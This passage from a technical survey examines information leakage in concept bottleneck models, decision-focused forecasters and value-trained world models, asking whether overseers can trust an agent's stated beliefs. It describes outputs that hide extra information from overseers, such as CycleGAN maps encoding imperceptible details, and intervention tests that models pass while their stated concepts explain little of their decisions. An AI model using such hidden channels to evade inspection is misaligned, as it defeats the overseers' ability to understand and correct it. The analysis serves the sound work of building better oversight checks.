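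Parisini and colleagues observed a very similar pattern when they plotted the scores for c₁. They compared a hard model, which learns its concepts separately and rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, with soft models, which learn jointly and pass on the unrounded score. Before rounding, the hard model's scores looked like the true concept, except for a group of uncertain cases near 0.5. In a soft model with λ = 1, the scores also varied with c₂ and y, although concept accuracy was essentially the same. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of scores for c₁ looked more like the answer than like c₁.

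The variation at λ = 1 counts as extra encoding if the score is read as yes or no, and as distortion if it is read as a probability. Rounding removes the small variation only if it happens before the label predictor receives the score, so rounding only the number on the overseer's screen doesn't change what the label predictor can use.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measure, I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that all the scores together give about the label once all the true concepts are known. It is estimated by comparing classifiers trained with and without the scores, as in the earlier test for goal information. In the OR task this measure is zero for every model, no matter how distorted its scores are, because c₁ and c₂ already determine y. It detects information from outside the concept set, while the score of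 Parisini and colleagues also detects information that has moved from one concept to another. An overseer who wants to trust each stated belief separately needs both measures.

### Leakage under separate, sequential and joint training

Researchers described the problem before they had good measures of it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a prediction, and found that a concept predictor could be accurate without relying only on the concept's own features. They recommended separate training with hard concepts. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a label predictor can exploit soft scores, as described earlier.

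Separate training with hard scores produces the least leakage. For these models, both leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues were statistically indistinguishable from zero on every dataset they tested. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which trains small networks to predict each concept from the scores for the others, was well above zero for the same models. On skin-lesion images, the Oracle Impurity Score had a correlation of −0.06 with intervention failures, compared with 0.49 for the task-leakage score. Anyone measuring leakage in an agent should therefore first test the measure on a module that can't leak.

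According to Makonnen and colleagues, Mahinpei's group found that hard scores can leak too, though more weakly. Parisini and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that hard models have no leakage by definition. Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but the errors in that bit can still be informative. For example, if a detector of black wings gives false alarms mostly for one species, those false alarms help to identify the species.

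There is less evidence on sequential training, and it is older. Parisini and colleagues rely on the 2021 work for the conclusion that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones, and did not train sequential models. Later work on separately trained belief models in reinforcement learning addresses the same question in agents.

Joint training produces leakage that accuracy figures can miss. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on the computer-generated images of 3dshapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the task label perfectly. The researchers then intervened by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. When every concept was replaced, the first model was as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the second was 67 percentage points less accurate. The second model's concept predictions were already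 correct once rounded, so the intervention can only have removed details that its label predictor relied on.

Leakage is worse when the output is more expressive. A logit, the unbounded number that a network converts into a probability, has more room for hidden detail than the probability itself. On the synthetic dataset TabularToy, with λ = 5, a soft model and a logit model had similar concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5%, but after full intervention the logit model had a shortfall of 30 points and the soft model had none.

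Increasing λ, the weight on the concept loss, reduces leakage, and Makonnen and colleagues found the same trend in a preliminary experiment with jointly trained soft models. But Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levelled off above zero, and that very high values of λ caused problems. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at each of the settings 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in soft models rose again at very high values.

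Two other causes of leakage are especially relevant to agents. The first is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. Parisini and colleagues changed three synthetic tasks so that a linear predictor given perfect concepts reached only 69%, 81% and 86% accuracy. Leakage was higher than in the original tasks in seven of nine comparisons, which fits the earlier argument about a decision threshold stuck in the wrong place. The second cause is an incomplete set of concepts. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts that the task required, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

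Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied incompleteness by withholding some factors from the concept labels and checking whether the networks' representations contained them anyway. They report how much information the representations contain about each withheld factor beyond what the concept labels provide, as a percentage of that factor's entropy. The table compares an ordinary network, a jointly trained concept bottleneck, and a bottleneck with their strongest penalty on extra information. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images built from a few known factors, CIFAR-10 contains photographs of everyday objects and animals, and AwA2 contains animal photographs.

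| | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld information, ordinary network | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Withheld information, concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Withheld information, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Task accuracy, concept bottleneck | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Task accuracy, strongest penalty | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

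On three of the five datasets, the concept bottleneck contained almost as much withheld information as the ordinary network. Some of it was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, the bottleneck retained 20.6% of the information about orientation, which had no bearing on the label. Task pressure therefore isn't the only source of extra information, which is another reason to compare an agent with copies trained for different goals before attributing leakage to its goal.

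The size of a leakage score is also a poor predictor of the leakage's effect. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the withheld information fell to 2.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 100%. With a medium penalty, the information fell to 0.2% and accuracy dropped to 32%. Either a small amount of this information was enough to solve the task, or the network encoded the label itself, which a measure based on withheld floor and wall colours would not detect.

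Conversely, a representation can contain information that the model doesn't use. On MPI3D, an autoregressive variant, which predicts the label from rounded concepts, had 28.2% withheld information in its representation but only 24.2% task accuracy. The rounding kept the information from the label predictor, so a probe applied before the rounding would have found leakage that had no effect on the answer.

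The penalty makes each concept's representation predictable from the true concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the representation towards one fixed value for "yes" and another for "no". This suits concepts that are clearly visible, but it would suit a belief module poorly, because it also penalises justified differences in confidence. If it rains on two days, the evidence beforehand may have justified a forecast of 60% for one and 90% for the other, and the penalty would pull both forecasts towards the same value. A version for agents would have to compare the representation with the exact posterior instead of the outcome.

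### Hidden detail in a readable image

An image has much more room for extra information than a list of concept scores. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a well-known early example of an image carrying such information. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs. In this case, one network turned aerial photographs into street maps and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded maps that looked like real street maps and reconstructed photographs that matched the originals.

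A street map leaves out most of what an aerial photograph shows, yet the reconstructed photographs contained details, such as small features on roofs, that were not visible in the maps. The researchers found that the first network had encoded these details as faint, high-frequency variations in the map's colours, and that the second network had learned to decode them. The researchers could also alter a map almost imperceptibly so that the second network produced a photograph of a different place.

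This is extra encoding in a medium that people can read. The map could be correct and still carry hidden information. The training objective did not explicitly require hidden information, but the reconstruction error rewarded it and the check on the map's appearance did not penalise it. A belief module that outputs a picture or a paragraph would have similar room for hidden information, so a person's ability to understand its output is weak evidence that they have seen everything the decision module uses.

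### The case for benign leakage

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of it is necessary. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will require. A model restricted to concepts that don't determine the answer has to be inaccurate. It can't reliably identify reptiles, for example, if nobody labelled scales. The paper cites user studies suggesting that people are unwilling to give up much accuracy for interpretability. Generating concepts automatically with large pretrained models doesn't solve this, since the resulting classifiers still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

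He therefore proposes to control leakage rather than eliminate it. Suppose each concept's representation consists of a part C̄ᵢ that encodes the concept and a residual Rᵢ that encodes something else. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Here X is the input, and the residual R supplies everything the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts.
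- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The subscript −i means all the other concepts. What concept i adds about the label sits in the part that an intervention changes.

To encourage this, he adds to the training loss the task error after all predicted concepts have been replaced with their true values. Under his assumptions, which include that interventions leave the residual intact, the lowest achievable error is H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). H(Y | C) doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the error means maximising the information the residual adds about the label beyond the concepts. This guarantees sufficiency at best. For localisation, he hypothesises that networks favour simple solutions, and that using the concept value supplied by an intervention is simpler than encoding the same fact again elsewhere.

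His main experiment used CUB with only 22 of its 112 attributes. The leaky model was a hybrid with 22 concept scores and 500 unlabeled activations. With the new loss term, it reached 73.3% task accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a separately trained concept bottleneck. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, scoring 93.7% and 93.9% on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. The hybrid also responded better to interventions, and after several of them it was more accurate than the separately trained model was with all 22 concepts corrected.

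Without the extra loss term, correcting concepts on the incomplete dataset barely improved large hybrids, joint logit models and some others, or made them worse. When all 112 concepts were available, corrections did help the same kinds of model, though less than they helped the separately trained one. So interventions failed when concepts were missing and training had not prepared the label predictor for corrections, and leakage alone was not enough to make them fail.

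He also examined which inputs the label predictors weighted most heavily. On average, the hybrid and the separately trained model shared 4.31 of their top five inputs for a species. Two separately trained models with different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the separately trained model. In another test, he applied the extra term to an ordinary network with no concept loss. Correcting 22 chosen neurons during training was enough to make them track the concepts, with an average score of 80.8% on the same measure as before.

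The results held on four more datasets for models whose interventions leave the residual intact. On a version of AwA2 with 9 of its 85 concepts, even joint soft models beat separately trained ones before any intervention. But the joint soft models' accuracy initially fell as he corrected concepts, because each correction overwrote the score that carried the leaked information. On SUN, a scene dataset with only about 20 images per class, he also had to switch off a random 75% of the residual activations during training to discourage memorisation.

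This is a good argument against treating every leak as a failure, and it applies to many agents. A belief module that outputs the full posterior needs no residual, because the posterior is sufficient for acting well. But a module with labels for only twenty facts in a complicated environment has the same problem as the bird classifier with 22 attributes. Prohibiting all other information would make the agent worse at its task, perhaps so much worse that nobody would use it.

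His defence of interpretability is weaker. He argues that when concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, but this confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. A hard, separately trained model may lack the concepts to explain why a bird belongs to its species, but its stated concepts completely determine its prediction. The hybrid's stated concepts only partly determine its prediction. The overlap in weights doesn't settle the matter either, because the 500 residual activations are unconstrained in size, and many small weights can add up to a large effect.

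### Whether passing an intervention test is enough

An intervention test measures whether correcting a stated concept improves the final answer. An overseer usually also needs to know whether the stated concepts account for the answer. A model can do well on an intervention test even when its stated concepts account for little of its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid is an example, since its 26-point accuracy advantage comes largely from activations with no stated meaning.

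Parisini and colleagues conclude that a bad result in an intervention test reliably reveals leakage, but a good result doesn't rule it out. Their clearest evidence comes from concept embedding models, which compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass a weighted mixture to the label predictor. An intervention selects the correct vector, but the network computes both vectors from the image, so the selected one can still carry information about the label. Some of these models showed no shortfall after full intervention despite severe leakage. In earlier work with CUB, removing up to 90% of the labelled concepts left the task accuracy of concept embedding models essentially unchanged.

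Interventions can improve accuracy for the wrong reason. In embedding models trained on TabularToy and CUB, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector for a concept's true state carried more information about the label than the vector for its false state. Correcting a concept could then improve the answer by selecting the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept itself contributed. The researchers attribute this difference to training with interventions, and they did not find it on their other three datasets. Because it can occur, an overseer can't take a rise in accuracy as proof that the model uses the concept as intended.

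In the same models, leakage into the concept probabilities declined as the researchers increased the concept loss and the rate of interventions during training, but the vectors came to carry more information about other concepts. Because the label predictor worked from the vectors, an overseer who monitored only the probabilities would have seen steady improvement while watching the wrong output.

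The benign-leakage loss makes intervention tests even less informative, because it trains the model on the same procedure that the test uses. It also rewards the residual for carrying as much as possible of the information that the concepts leave out. That is reasonable for accuracy, but it makes it harder for an overseer to trace decisions to stated facts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may severely weaken the response to interventions when the data change after training, and he doesn't try to rebut concerns that label predictors will exploit misleading correlations, both problems that would worry an agent's overseer.

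A better check would hold the stated concepts fixed and vary everything else. With the hybrid, an investigator could take pairs of photographs with identical values for all 22 concepts, swap their 500 residual activations, and measure how often the predicted species changes. A hard model's prediction would never change, because the model receives only the concepts. For a leaky model, the rate of change would show how often the stated concepts fail to determine the prediction. In an agent, the investigator could test whether the residual contains information about the goal by swapping it between episodes with the same stated beliefs but different goals.

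The hybrid layout has one advantage for such checks, because its residual occupies known activations rather than the fine detail of the concept scores. An agent's designers could likewise give the residual its own limited-capacity channel outside the belief module. The stated beliefs could then keep their meaning if training doesn't distort them. But they would explain only part of what the agent does, and an overseer looking for deception would have to examine the other channel too.

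## Experiments with predictors and world models trained for decisions

Decision-focused learning uses payoffs to train a predictor, whereas a concept bottleneck learns only to predict one fact from other facts. Suppose a delivery company has to choose a route before it knows the travel times. A network (the belief module) forecasts the time on each road, and a standard solver (the decision module) then finds the route with the lowest total forecast time. *PyEPO* (Tang and Khalil, 2022), which introduces a software library for such systems, describes two ways to train the network. In two-stage training, the network learns to match the true times. In end-to-end training, it learns from the quality of the route that its forecasts lead to.

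The usual measure of quality is regret, the extra cost of relying on the forecast instead of the truth. If c is the list of true costs, ĉ the forecast and w*(·) the solver's choice for a given list, then

regret = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

This setting is useful for studying leakage because the solver has no weights to train, so it can't learn to undo a recoded forecast. The data also include the true costs, so researchers can measure how far the forecasts have moved from them.

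### Forecasts that only have to pick the right option

Suppose one road takes 10 minutes and another takes 12. A forecast of 30 and 36 minutes is badly wrong, but the solver still picks the first road, so regret is zero. A forecast of 11.5 and 11 is much closer to the truth, but the solver picks the second road, which takes 2 minutes longer. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) states the general rule that when the total cost is a weighted sum of the predicted costs, multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive constant leaves the decision loss unchanged. Unlike the rescaling of probabilities described earlier, this rescaling needs no matching change in the utilities, so the belief module can make it alone.

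*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) plots the two-option case on a plane, with one predicted cost on each axis. Every forecast on the correct side of the 45-degree line leads to the best choice, so forecasts trained for decisions can lie further from the truth than forecasts trained for accuracy. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) derives how far a forecast can move before the choice changes. The larger the difference between the two costs, the further a forecast can be distorted without changing the choice. For the two roads, the distance is 2/√2, or about 1.4 minutes in the plane. If the second road took 30 minutes, it would be about 14 minutes.

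When one of the costs being compared is known, the forecast for the other can't be rescaled freely. In Liu's example, one route always costs 1 and the cost of the other depends on a variable x, such as the weather, so tripling the forecast for the uncertain route could change the decision. But accuracy matters only near the point where the two costs are equal. A straight line fitted by least squares matches the data well but puts that point at x = 4, when it should be around x = 1. Another line fits the data worse but puts the point in the right place. Since a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, the goal determines where it fits. The costs it gives elsewhere are wrong, so this is distortion, although it results from the same limited capacity that leads to selection.

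*A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) points out that decision loss grows in proportion to the true costs, so the same percentage error counts ten times as much on a 100-minute journey as on a 10-minute one. A forecaster with limited capacity will therefore tend to be more accurate about high-cost cases.

Regret itself is a poor training signal, because a small change in a forecast usually leaves the route unchanged and the gradient is zero. Researchers use substitutes, of which SPO+ is a common one. For two options it reduces to

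max(0, true gap − 2 × predicted gap)

where each gap is the cost of the truly worse option minus the cost of the better one. With true costs of 10 and 12, the penalty disappears once the predicted gap reaches 1 minute. The forecast of 30 and 36 has a gap of 6 and incurs no penalty. A forecast of 10 and 10.5 incurs a penalty of 1, although it also leads to the right road. SPO+ therefore pushes small gaps up without pulling large ones down, as long as the same road is always faster. If the second road is sometimes faster under the same conditions, a large gap in favour of the first becomes costly on those days, and the noise in the data limits the drift.

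### How far the forecasts move

Tang and Khalil found that training on decision loss can shift predictions by a multiplicative factor. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, observed similar shifts and measured forecast error alongside regret. In their cleanest comparison, they trained the same small neural network on either squared error or SPO+ for two kinds of synthetic problem, with regret expressed as a percentage of the lowest possible cost.

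| Problem | Regret, trained for accuracy | Regret, trained for decisions | Squared error, trained for accuracy | Squared error, trained for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow, dataset 1 | 5.06% | 4.63% | 0.34 | 1.92 |
| Network flow, dataset 2 | 9.44% | 9.43% | 0.61 | 1.80 |
| Portfolio, dataset 1 | 14.46% | 14.74% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Portfolio, dataset 2 | 21.98% | 23.55% | 0.45 | 0.71 |

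Decision training increased the squared error in every case, by a factor of nearly six in the first. Decisions improved noticeably in one case, stayed almost the same in another and became worse in the two portfolio problems. Most of this distortion therefore arose because the training loss did little to prevent it, rather than because better decisions required it.

Yang and colleagues also used data from the ride-hailing company DiDi, which divides a subsidy budget among 105 cities according to how much it expects subsidies to raise demand in each. DiDi's existing model, a set of decision trees trained for accuracy, had a regret of 2.54% and a squared error of 0.45. A neural network trained on SPO+ had a lower regret of 2.40% but a higher squared error of 2.04. The two models differ in type as well as training, so not all of the extra error comes from the decision loss.

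The true values in the DiDi data cluster around two peaks, but the decision-trained network's forecasts had only one. Multiplying every forecast by the same constant would stretch the two peaks without merging them, so a common factor alone cannot explain the difference. An overseer could correct a common factor with a single known cost, but would find it harder to recover the two peaks.

All of this is distortion, because the output is supposed to be a travel time or a response to subsidies, and its value is wrong. The common factor carries no message to the decision module, because the solver's choice doesn't depend on it. If a trained network replaced the solver, the factor could become a signal, like the spare scale of the room scores in the charger robot.

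### Forecasts that absorb caution

Some distortions improve decisions. A shop orders newspapers each morning, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The shop loses 1 on each unsold paper and 3 on each missed sale. Suppose the solver orders the number that the forecaster predicts. Accurately forecasting the average, 50, gives an expected loss of 50, while forecasting 75 gives 37.5, the lowest possible. Training on decisions will therefore teach the forecaster to output 75. If the shop lost only 1 on each missed sale, the forecaster would learn to output 50, even though demand would be the same.

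Liu uses this newsvendor problem to show why predicting the average is not enough when the cost is non-linear, or when the unknown quantity limits which decisions are allowed. The forecast is distorted because the belief module passes the solver only a single number. That number doesn't show that demand might reach 90, so any caution has to be built into the forecast. If the belief module passed on the whole distribution, a solver given the two losses could compute 75 itself.

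Nguyen and colleagues provide experimental evidence from a packing problem. A network predicts the capacity of a knapsack, a solver chooses the items, and the system incurs a penalty if it has to correct an overfull knapsack. They tested three penalty levels.

| Penalty level | Regret after correction, trained for accuracy | Regret after correction, trained for decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
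| 10 | 1.21 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2.52 | 0.48 |

Regret rises almost linearly with the penalty for the network trained for accuracy, as expected when the forecasts stay the same and only the penalty changes. It rises much more slowly for the decision-trained network. Both systems use the same solver, so the difference must come from the forecasts. Most likely, the decision-trained network learned to understate the capacity, and understated it more when the penalty for overfilling was higher. That is the dose-response pattern to look for when varying a penalty, as argued earlier. However, the results varied considerably between runs, and a direct comparison of the capacity forecasts would be better evidence.

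A penalty does not always make a decision-trained system visibly more cautious. In another test, a network predicted the metal content of ore from ten suppliers, and the factory paid a penalty if its purchases contained too little copper or zinc. Before correction, 55.5% of the decision-trained system's purchases fell short, compared with 53.2% for the network trained for accuracy.

### What an accuracy term restores

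The simplest remedy is to add a loss for inaccurate forecasts. Squared error, like the Brier score, fixes the scale, so giving it even a small weight rules out the forecast of 30 and 36 when 10 and 12 would lead to the same route. The added loss cannot remove all distortion, however. In the newspaper example, the two losses are lowest at different forecasts, 50 and 75, so training on their sum would produce a forecast between them.

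*Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) examined how the accuracy loss and the decision loss interact during training. In an advertising problem, their gradients often pointed in conflicting directions, and the accuracy gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger, so adding the two without adjustment would let accuracy dominate. The method instead moves the weights in a direction halfway between the two gradients. One version keeps this balance throughout training, while the other gradually removes the accuracy signal.

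Regret, scaled so that 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst case, was 0.425 in the advertising problem with accuracy training, 0.163 with decision training and 0.102 with the constant balance. In a knapsack problem with weighted items, regret was 0.360, 0.330 and 0.201 respectively. It differed little in the portfolio problem, at 0.515, 0.517 and 0.504. Several of these averages have large margins of error. The paper reports regret rather than forecast error, so it does not show how much accuracy the method restored, but the results do show that keeping an accuracy signal need not make decisions worse. The version that removes the signal did about as well, with a regret of 0.100 in the advertising problem, but little prevents its forecasts from drifting by the end of training, so the constant balance is the better choice for an overseer.

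Yang and colleagues limit the drift directly. They start with a forecaster trained for accuracy and add a small network that multiplies each forecast by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Decision loss trains only this correction. The architecture enforces the range, so the root-mean-square error can rise by at most ε times the root-mean-square size of the original forecasts. On the DiDi data, the method had a regret of 2.39% and a squared error of 0.49. It matched the unrestricted network's decisions with about a quarter of that network's error.

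On the four synthetic datasets, where ε was 0.5, the correction reduced its starting model's regret by between 0.01 and 0.11 percentage points and increased its squared error by no more than 6%. When Yang and colleagues varied ε, the improvement in decisions levelled off above 0.2 while the error kept rising, so a narrow range gives most of the benefit. A range as wide as ε = 0.5 still allows large distortions, such as moving the newspaper forecast from 50 to 75. The range is also centred on the original forecast, so it preserves any mistakes in that forecast.

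Fixing the scale of the predicted costs makes training more reliable, as well as making the forecasts easier to read. Many decision-focused methods get a gradient by adding random noise to the predicted costs and observing how the solver's choice changes. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) explains that this works only if the noise and the costs are similar in size. Learning stalls if the costs drift so high that the noise no longer changes any decision, and if they drift too low, the noise alone determines the choice.

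### World models weighted by return

A world model predicts what follows each action. It contains the agent's version of the transition rule T, which is used in the prediction step when computing the exact posterior, so a distorted world model also distorts later beliefs about the state.

Most methods train the world model for accuracy and the policy for reward. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, object that a more accurate model doesn't always produce a better policy, since a small mistake in a critical state can be costly and a large one in a state the agent never visits is harmless. They propose a single objective for both parts. It treats the whole course of events, or trajectory τ, as an unknown, and treats the return R(τ) as the probability that the trajectory solves the task. If p(τ) is the real probability of a trajectory, the model that maximises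 the objective is

q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′)

with the sum (or an integral) over all trajectories. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, with returns of 1 and 3. Their weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Dividing by the total of 2 gives 25% for the worse outcome and 75% for the better one.

This is the general kind of distortion described earlier, with each outcome weighted by its return. The 75% is the probability of the better outcome *given that the task was solved*. An overseer who takes it as the probability that the action will turn out well will be wrong by 25 percentage points.

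The obvious worry is that the agent will overestimate its own prospects. Its expected return under the distorted model is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, while the true figure is 2. Eysenbach and colleagues reply that the policy doesn't train on the original reward. It trains on an augmented reward, which includes the term log(p/q) and so penalises outcomes that are more common in the model than in reality. In a one-step version of the example, the augmented rewards are:

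- worse outcome: log 1 + log(0.5/0.25) = log 2
- better outcome: log 3 + log(0.5/0.75) = log 2

Both equal the logarithm of the true expected return. More generally, the paper proves that the objective is a lower bound on this logarithm for any model and policy, despite the optimism.

The reply holds for that estimate but not for the stated probabilities. In the example, the objective would be about 0.55 (the average of log 1 and log 3) with an accurate model and about 0.69 (log 2) with the distorted one. This objective therefore rewards the distortion, whereas ordinary reward training merely fails to penalise many distortions.

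The true transition probabilities are unknown, so the practical method trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from the model's and uses its output to estimate p/q. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal. The method then trains the world model to generate next states that have a high estimated value and that the classifier labels as real, so value directly affects the world model's weights. An overseer who knew that a correction was necessary could in principle use the classifier to undo the distortion, because multiplying 0.25 by 2 and 0.75 by ⅔ recovers the true probability of 0.5 for each outcome.

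The result applies only to stochastic environments. If an action always has the same outcome, weighting by return leaves that outcome's probability at 100%. The ideal weighting also can't create outcomes that never happen, since zero times any return is zero. In numerical simulations, the objective led to policies with high reward, and its optimistic dynamics could help exploration. A larger-scale algorithm loosely based on the objective was competitive with earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

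### Optimism as a training tool

*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar bias deliberately, to keep an agent from getting stuck with a mistaken model. This can happen when an agent fits its model to its own experience and then acts on it, because it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In the same way, someone who has one bad meal at a café and always goes to another nearby will form an accurate opinion of the café they visit, but may stay wrong about the one they avoid.

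Kumar and Becker's 1982 method counters this by choosing the model that maximises the fit to the data plus α times the best expected reward the model allows. Suppose each trial of an action earns either 1 point or nothing, and half the trials so far have earned the point. With α = 0.4, the estimated chance of success rises from 50% to about 60%. With α = 0.04, it rises to 51%. The theory requires α to shrink to zero as data accumulate, but more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of observations. The model then converges to the truth on average over time. The agent uses the temporary distortion to collect better evidence.

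Mete and colleagues adapt the idea to neural world models, which train their policies on imagined trajectories. In a simplified notation, the extra loss is

−α Σ A · log p(s′ | s, a) − η Σ H

A is the advantage, which measures how much better an imagined trajectory turned out than the agent's value estimate predicted. Training raises the model's probability for the transition to s′ when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. H is the entropy of the predicted next state, weighted by η to keep the model from becoming too certain of one outcome. The usual accuracy loss still pulls the predictions towards the recorded data. Reinforcement learning normally uses this formula to make good actions more likely, but here it makes the model assign more probability to good events.

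The paper adds the loss to two existing world-model agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, without changing their architectures. On Atari100K, a set of Atari games with limited practice, the optimistic DreamerV3 had a mean score of 152.68% of a human reference score, compared with 97.45% for the original. This is a gain of 55 percentage points, or about 57% in relative terms, though the paper calls it a 55% improvement. Rewards are rare in both Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. On Private Eye, the optimistic version earned nearly twice as much as the original after 40 million samples, while on Montezuma's Revenge the two reached the same score.

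These results make it harder to dismiss distortion as a training fault, since it can help exploration. But game scores do not measure how far the model's predictions moved from the real transition probabilities. An overseer would need to measure this in the finished agent, after α has had its effect, because the theoretical guarantee concerns the limit of a much simpler learning procedure. A designer who wants both exploration and readable predictions could also train two world models on the same data, an optimistic one for training the policy and an accurate one for inspection. The accurate model would show what the data support, but not what the policy learned to expect.

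### Models that only have to get values right

Some world models have no explicit predictions to distort. In a value-equivalent model, the simulated states need not resemble real ones, provided that plans receive the right values. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal definition. Given a set of policies Π and a set of value functions V, a model is value equivalent of order k if, for every policy in Π and every function in V, it correctly predicts the expected reward over the next k steps plus the discounted value of the state that follows. As k goes to infinity, the value functions no longer matter, and the model only has to give the correct long-run value of each policy in Π. If Π contains every deterministic policy, planning with the model is sure to find the best one.

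Suppose a red door and a green door lead to different rooms, each worth 5 points. A value-equivalent model can represent both rooms by the same internal state. This is selection, since the model drops a difference that doesn't affect reward. A decoder trained to draw the predicted room from that state might draw the room behind the red door in both cases, which would be wrong for the green door. The error would arise because the model wasn't trained to keep the information that distinguishes the rooms.

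MuZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, is the best-known system of this type. One network turns the current observation into an internal state, a second predicts the next internal state and the reward for an action, and a third estimates a value and suggests a policy for each state. MuZero uses these networks to search through possible moves. Training fits the model's predictions over several steps to the rewards that followed, an estimate of later value, and the proportion of the search devoted to each move. All the networks learn together, and no part of the loss requires the model to reconstruct an observation.

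MuZero's internal state therefore has to contain information about value and about the agent's own intended moves. As with the umbrella agent's value, finding this information with a probe would not establish leakage. If an overseer used a decoder to turn the internal state into a picture of the board, the suggested policy would be extra encoding relative to that picture. But experiments on one goal cannot show whether the suggested policy goes beyond what the position implies.

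Jinke He and colleagues tested the claim that MuZero learns correct values. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all in deterministic environments. For a given state and policy, they ran sequences of actions in the real environment and in the learned model, and compared the total rewards. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and the error grew as the policy became less like the one that had collected the training data. MuZero's model is therefore not value equivalent in the strong sense that would guarantee good planning.

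The agents still played well, and played much better with search than by following the suggested policy alone. One reason is that the suggested policy also guides the search towards moves the agent already favours, where the model is more accurate. The value network, which scores the positions at the end of each simulated sequence, may also contribute much of the benefit. He and colleagues suspect that the model's main role is to give the agent a richer way of representing values and policies, rather than to predict the consequences of new plans.

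This pattern matters for oversight even if it isn't leakage. An overseer may well want to know what the agent expects to happen if it acts differently, and MuZero's model is least reliable about those alternatives. This may be partly due to a lack of data, because any model is worse at predicting the results of actions it has rarely seen. To isolate the effect of training on value, researchers could train a second model to predict observations from the same recorded games, and test whether its errors grow as quickly as MuZero's when policies are less familiar.

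An older study shows that predicting only reward can hurt the agent too. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) used seven simulated control tasks to compare a model that predicted only future rewards with four designs that also predicted camera images. All five used the same planning method and, in one experiment, the same recorded data. The design that predicted both states and rewards in an internal space outscored the reward-only model on six tasks, including a running task where the scores were 502 and 217. On the seventh, both scored close to the maximum of 1,000. Performance was also more closely related to accuracy at predicting images than to accuracy at predicting rewards.

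Images provide a much denser training signal than reward, and a model that has to predict them has less freedom to discard facts. Selection by reward alone can therefore remove information the agent could have used, at least at this scale, even though reward is in theory enough to identify everything the task requires. But more accurate predictions did not always mean higher scores. When the agents collected their own data, some image-predicting designs occasionally outscored a planner with access to the true simulator. The planner's short horizon could lead to poor choices even with perfect predictions.

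QMDP-Net, the 2017 network with a built-in planner, shows how an inaccurate model can help. Its planner assumes, for simplicity, that all uncertainty about the state will disappear after the next step, so it undervalues actions whose purpose is to gather information. Trained end to end, QMDP-Net sometimes performed better than the same planning algorithm did with the correct model of the environment. A model trained through the planner can acquire errors that compensate for the planner's flaw, which an accurate model would leave in place. The umbrella agent's stuck threshold is a smaller example of the same effect. If engineers later replaced the planner with a better one, they would also have to retrain the model, because its errors would compensate for a flaw the new planner doesn't have.

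## Reinforcement-learning agents with enforced modules

The navigation agents of Zhang and colleagues learned from reward alone, like many of the systems described so far, but their architecture restricts what each module can compute. They are the best available test of how an enforced boundary affects a belief module trained together with the rest of the agent.

### The task and the four agents

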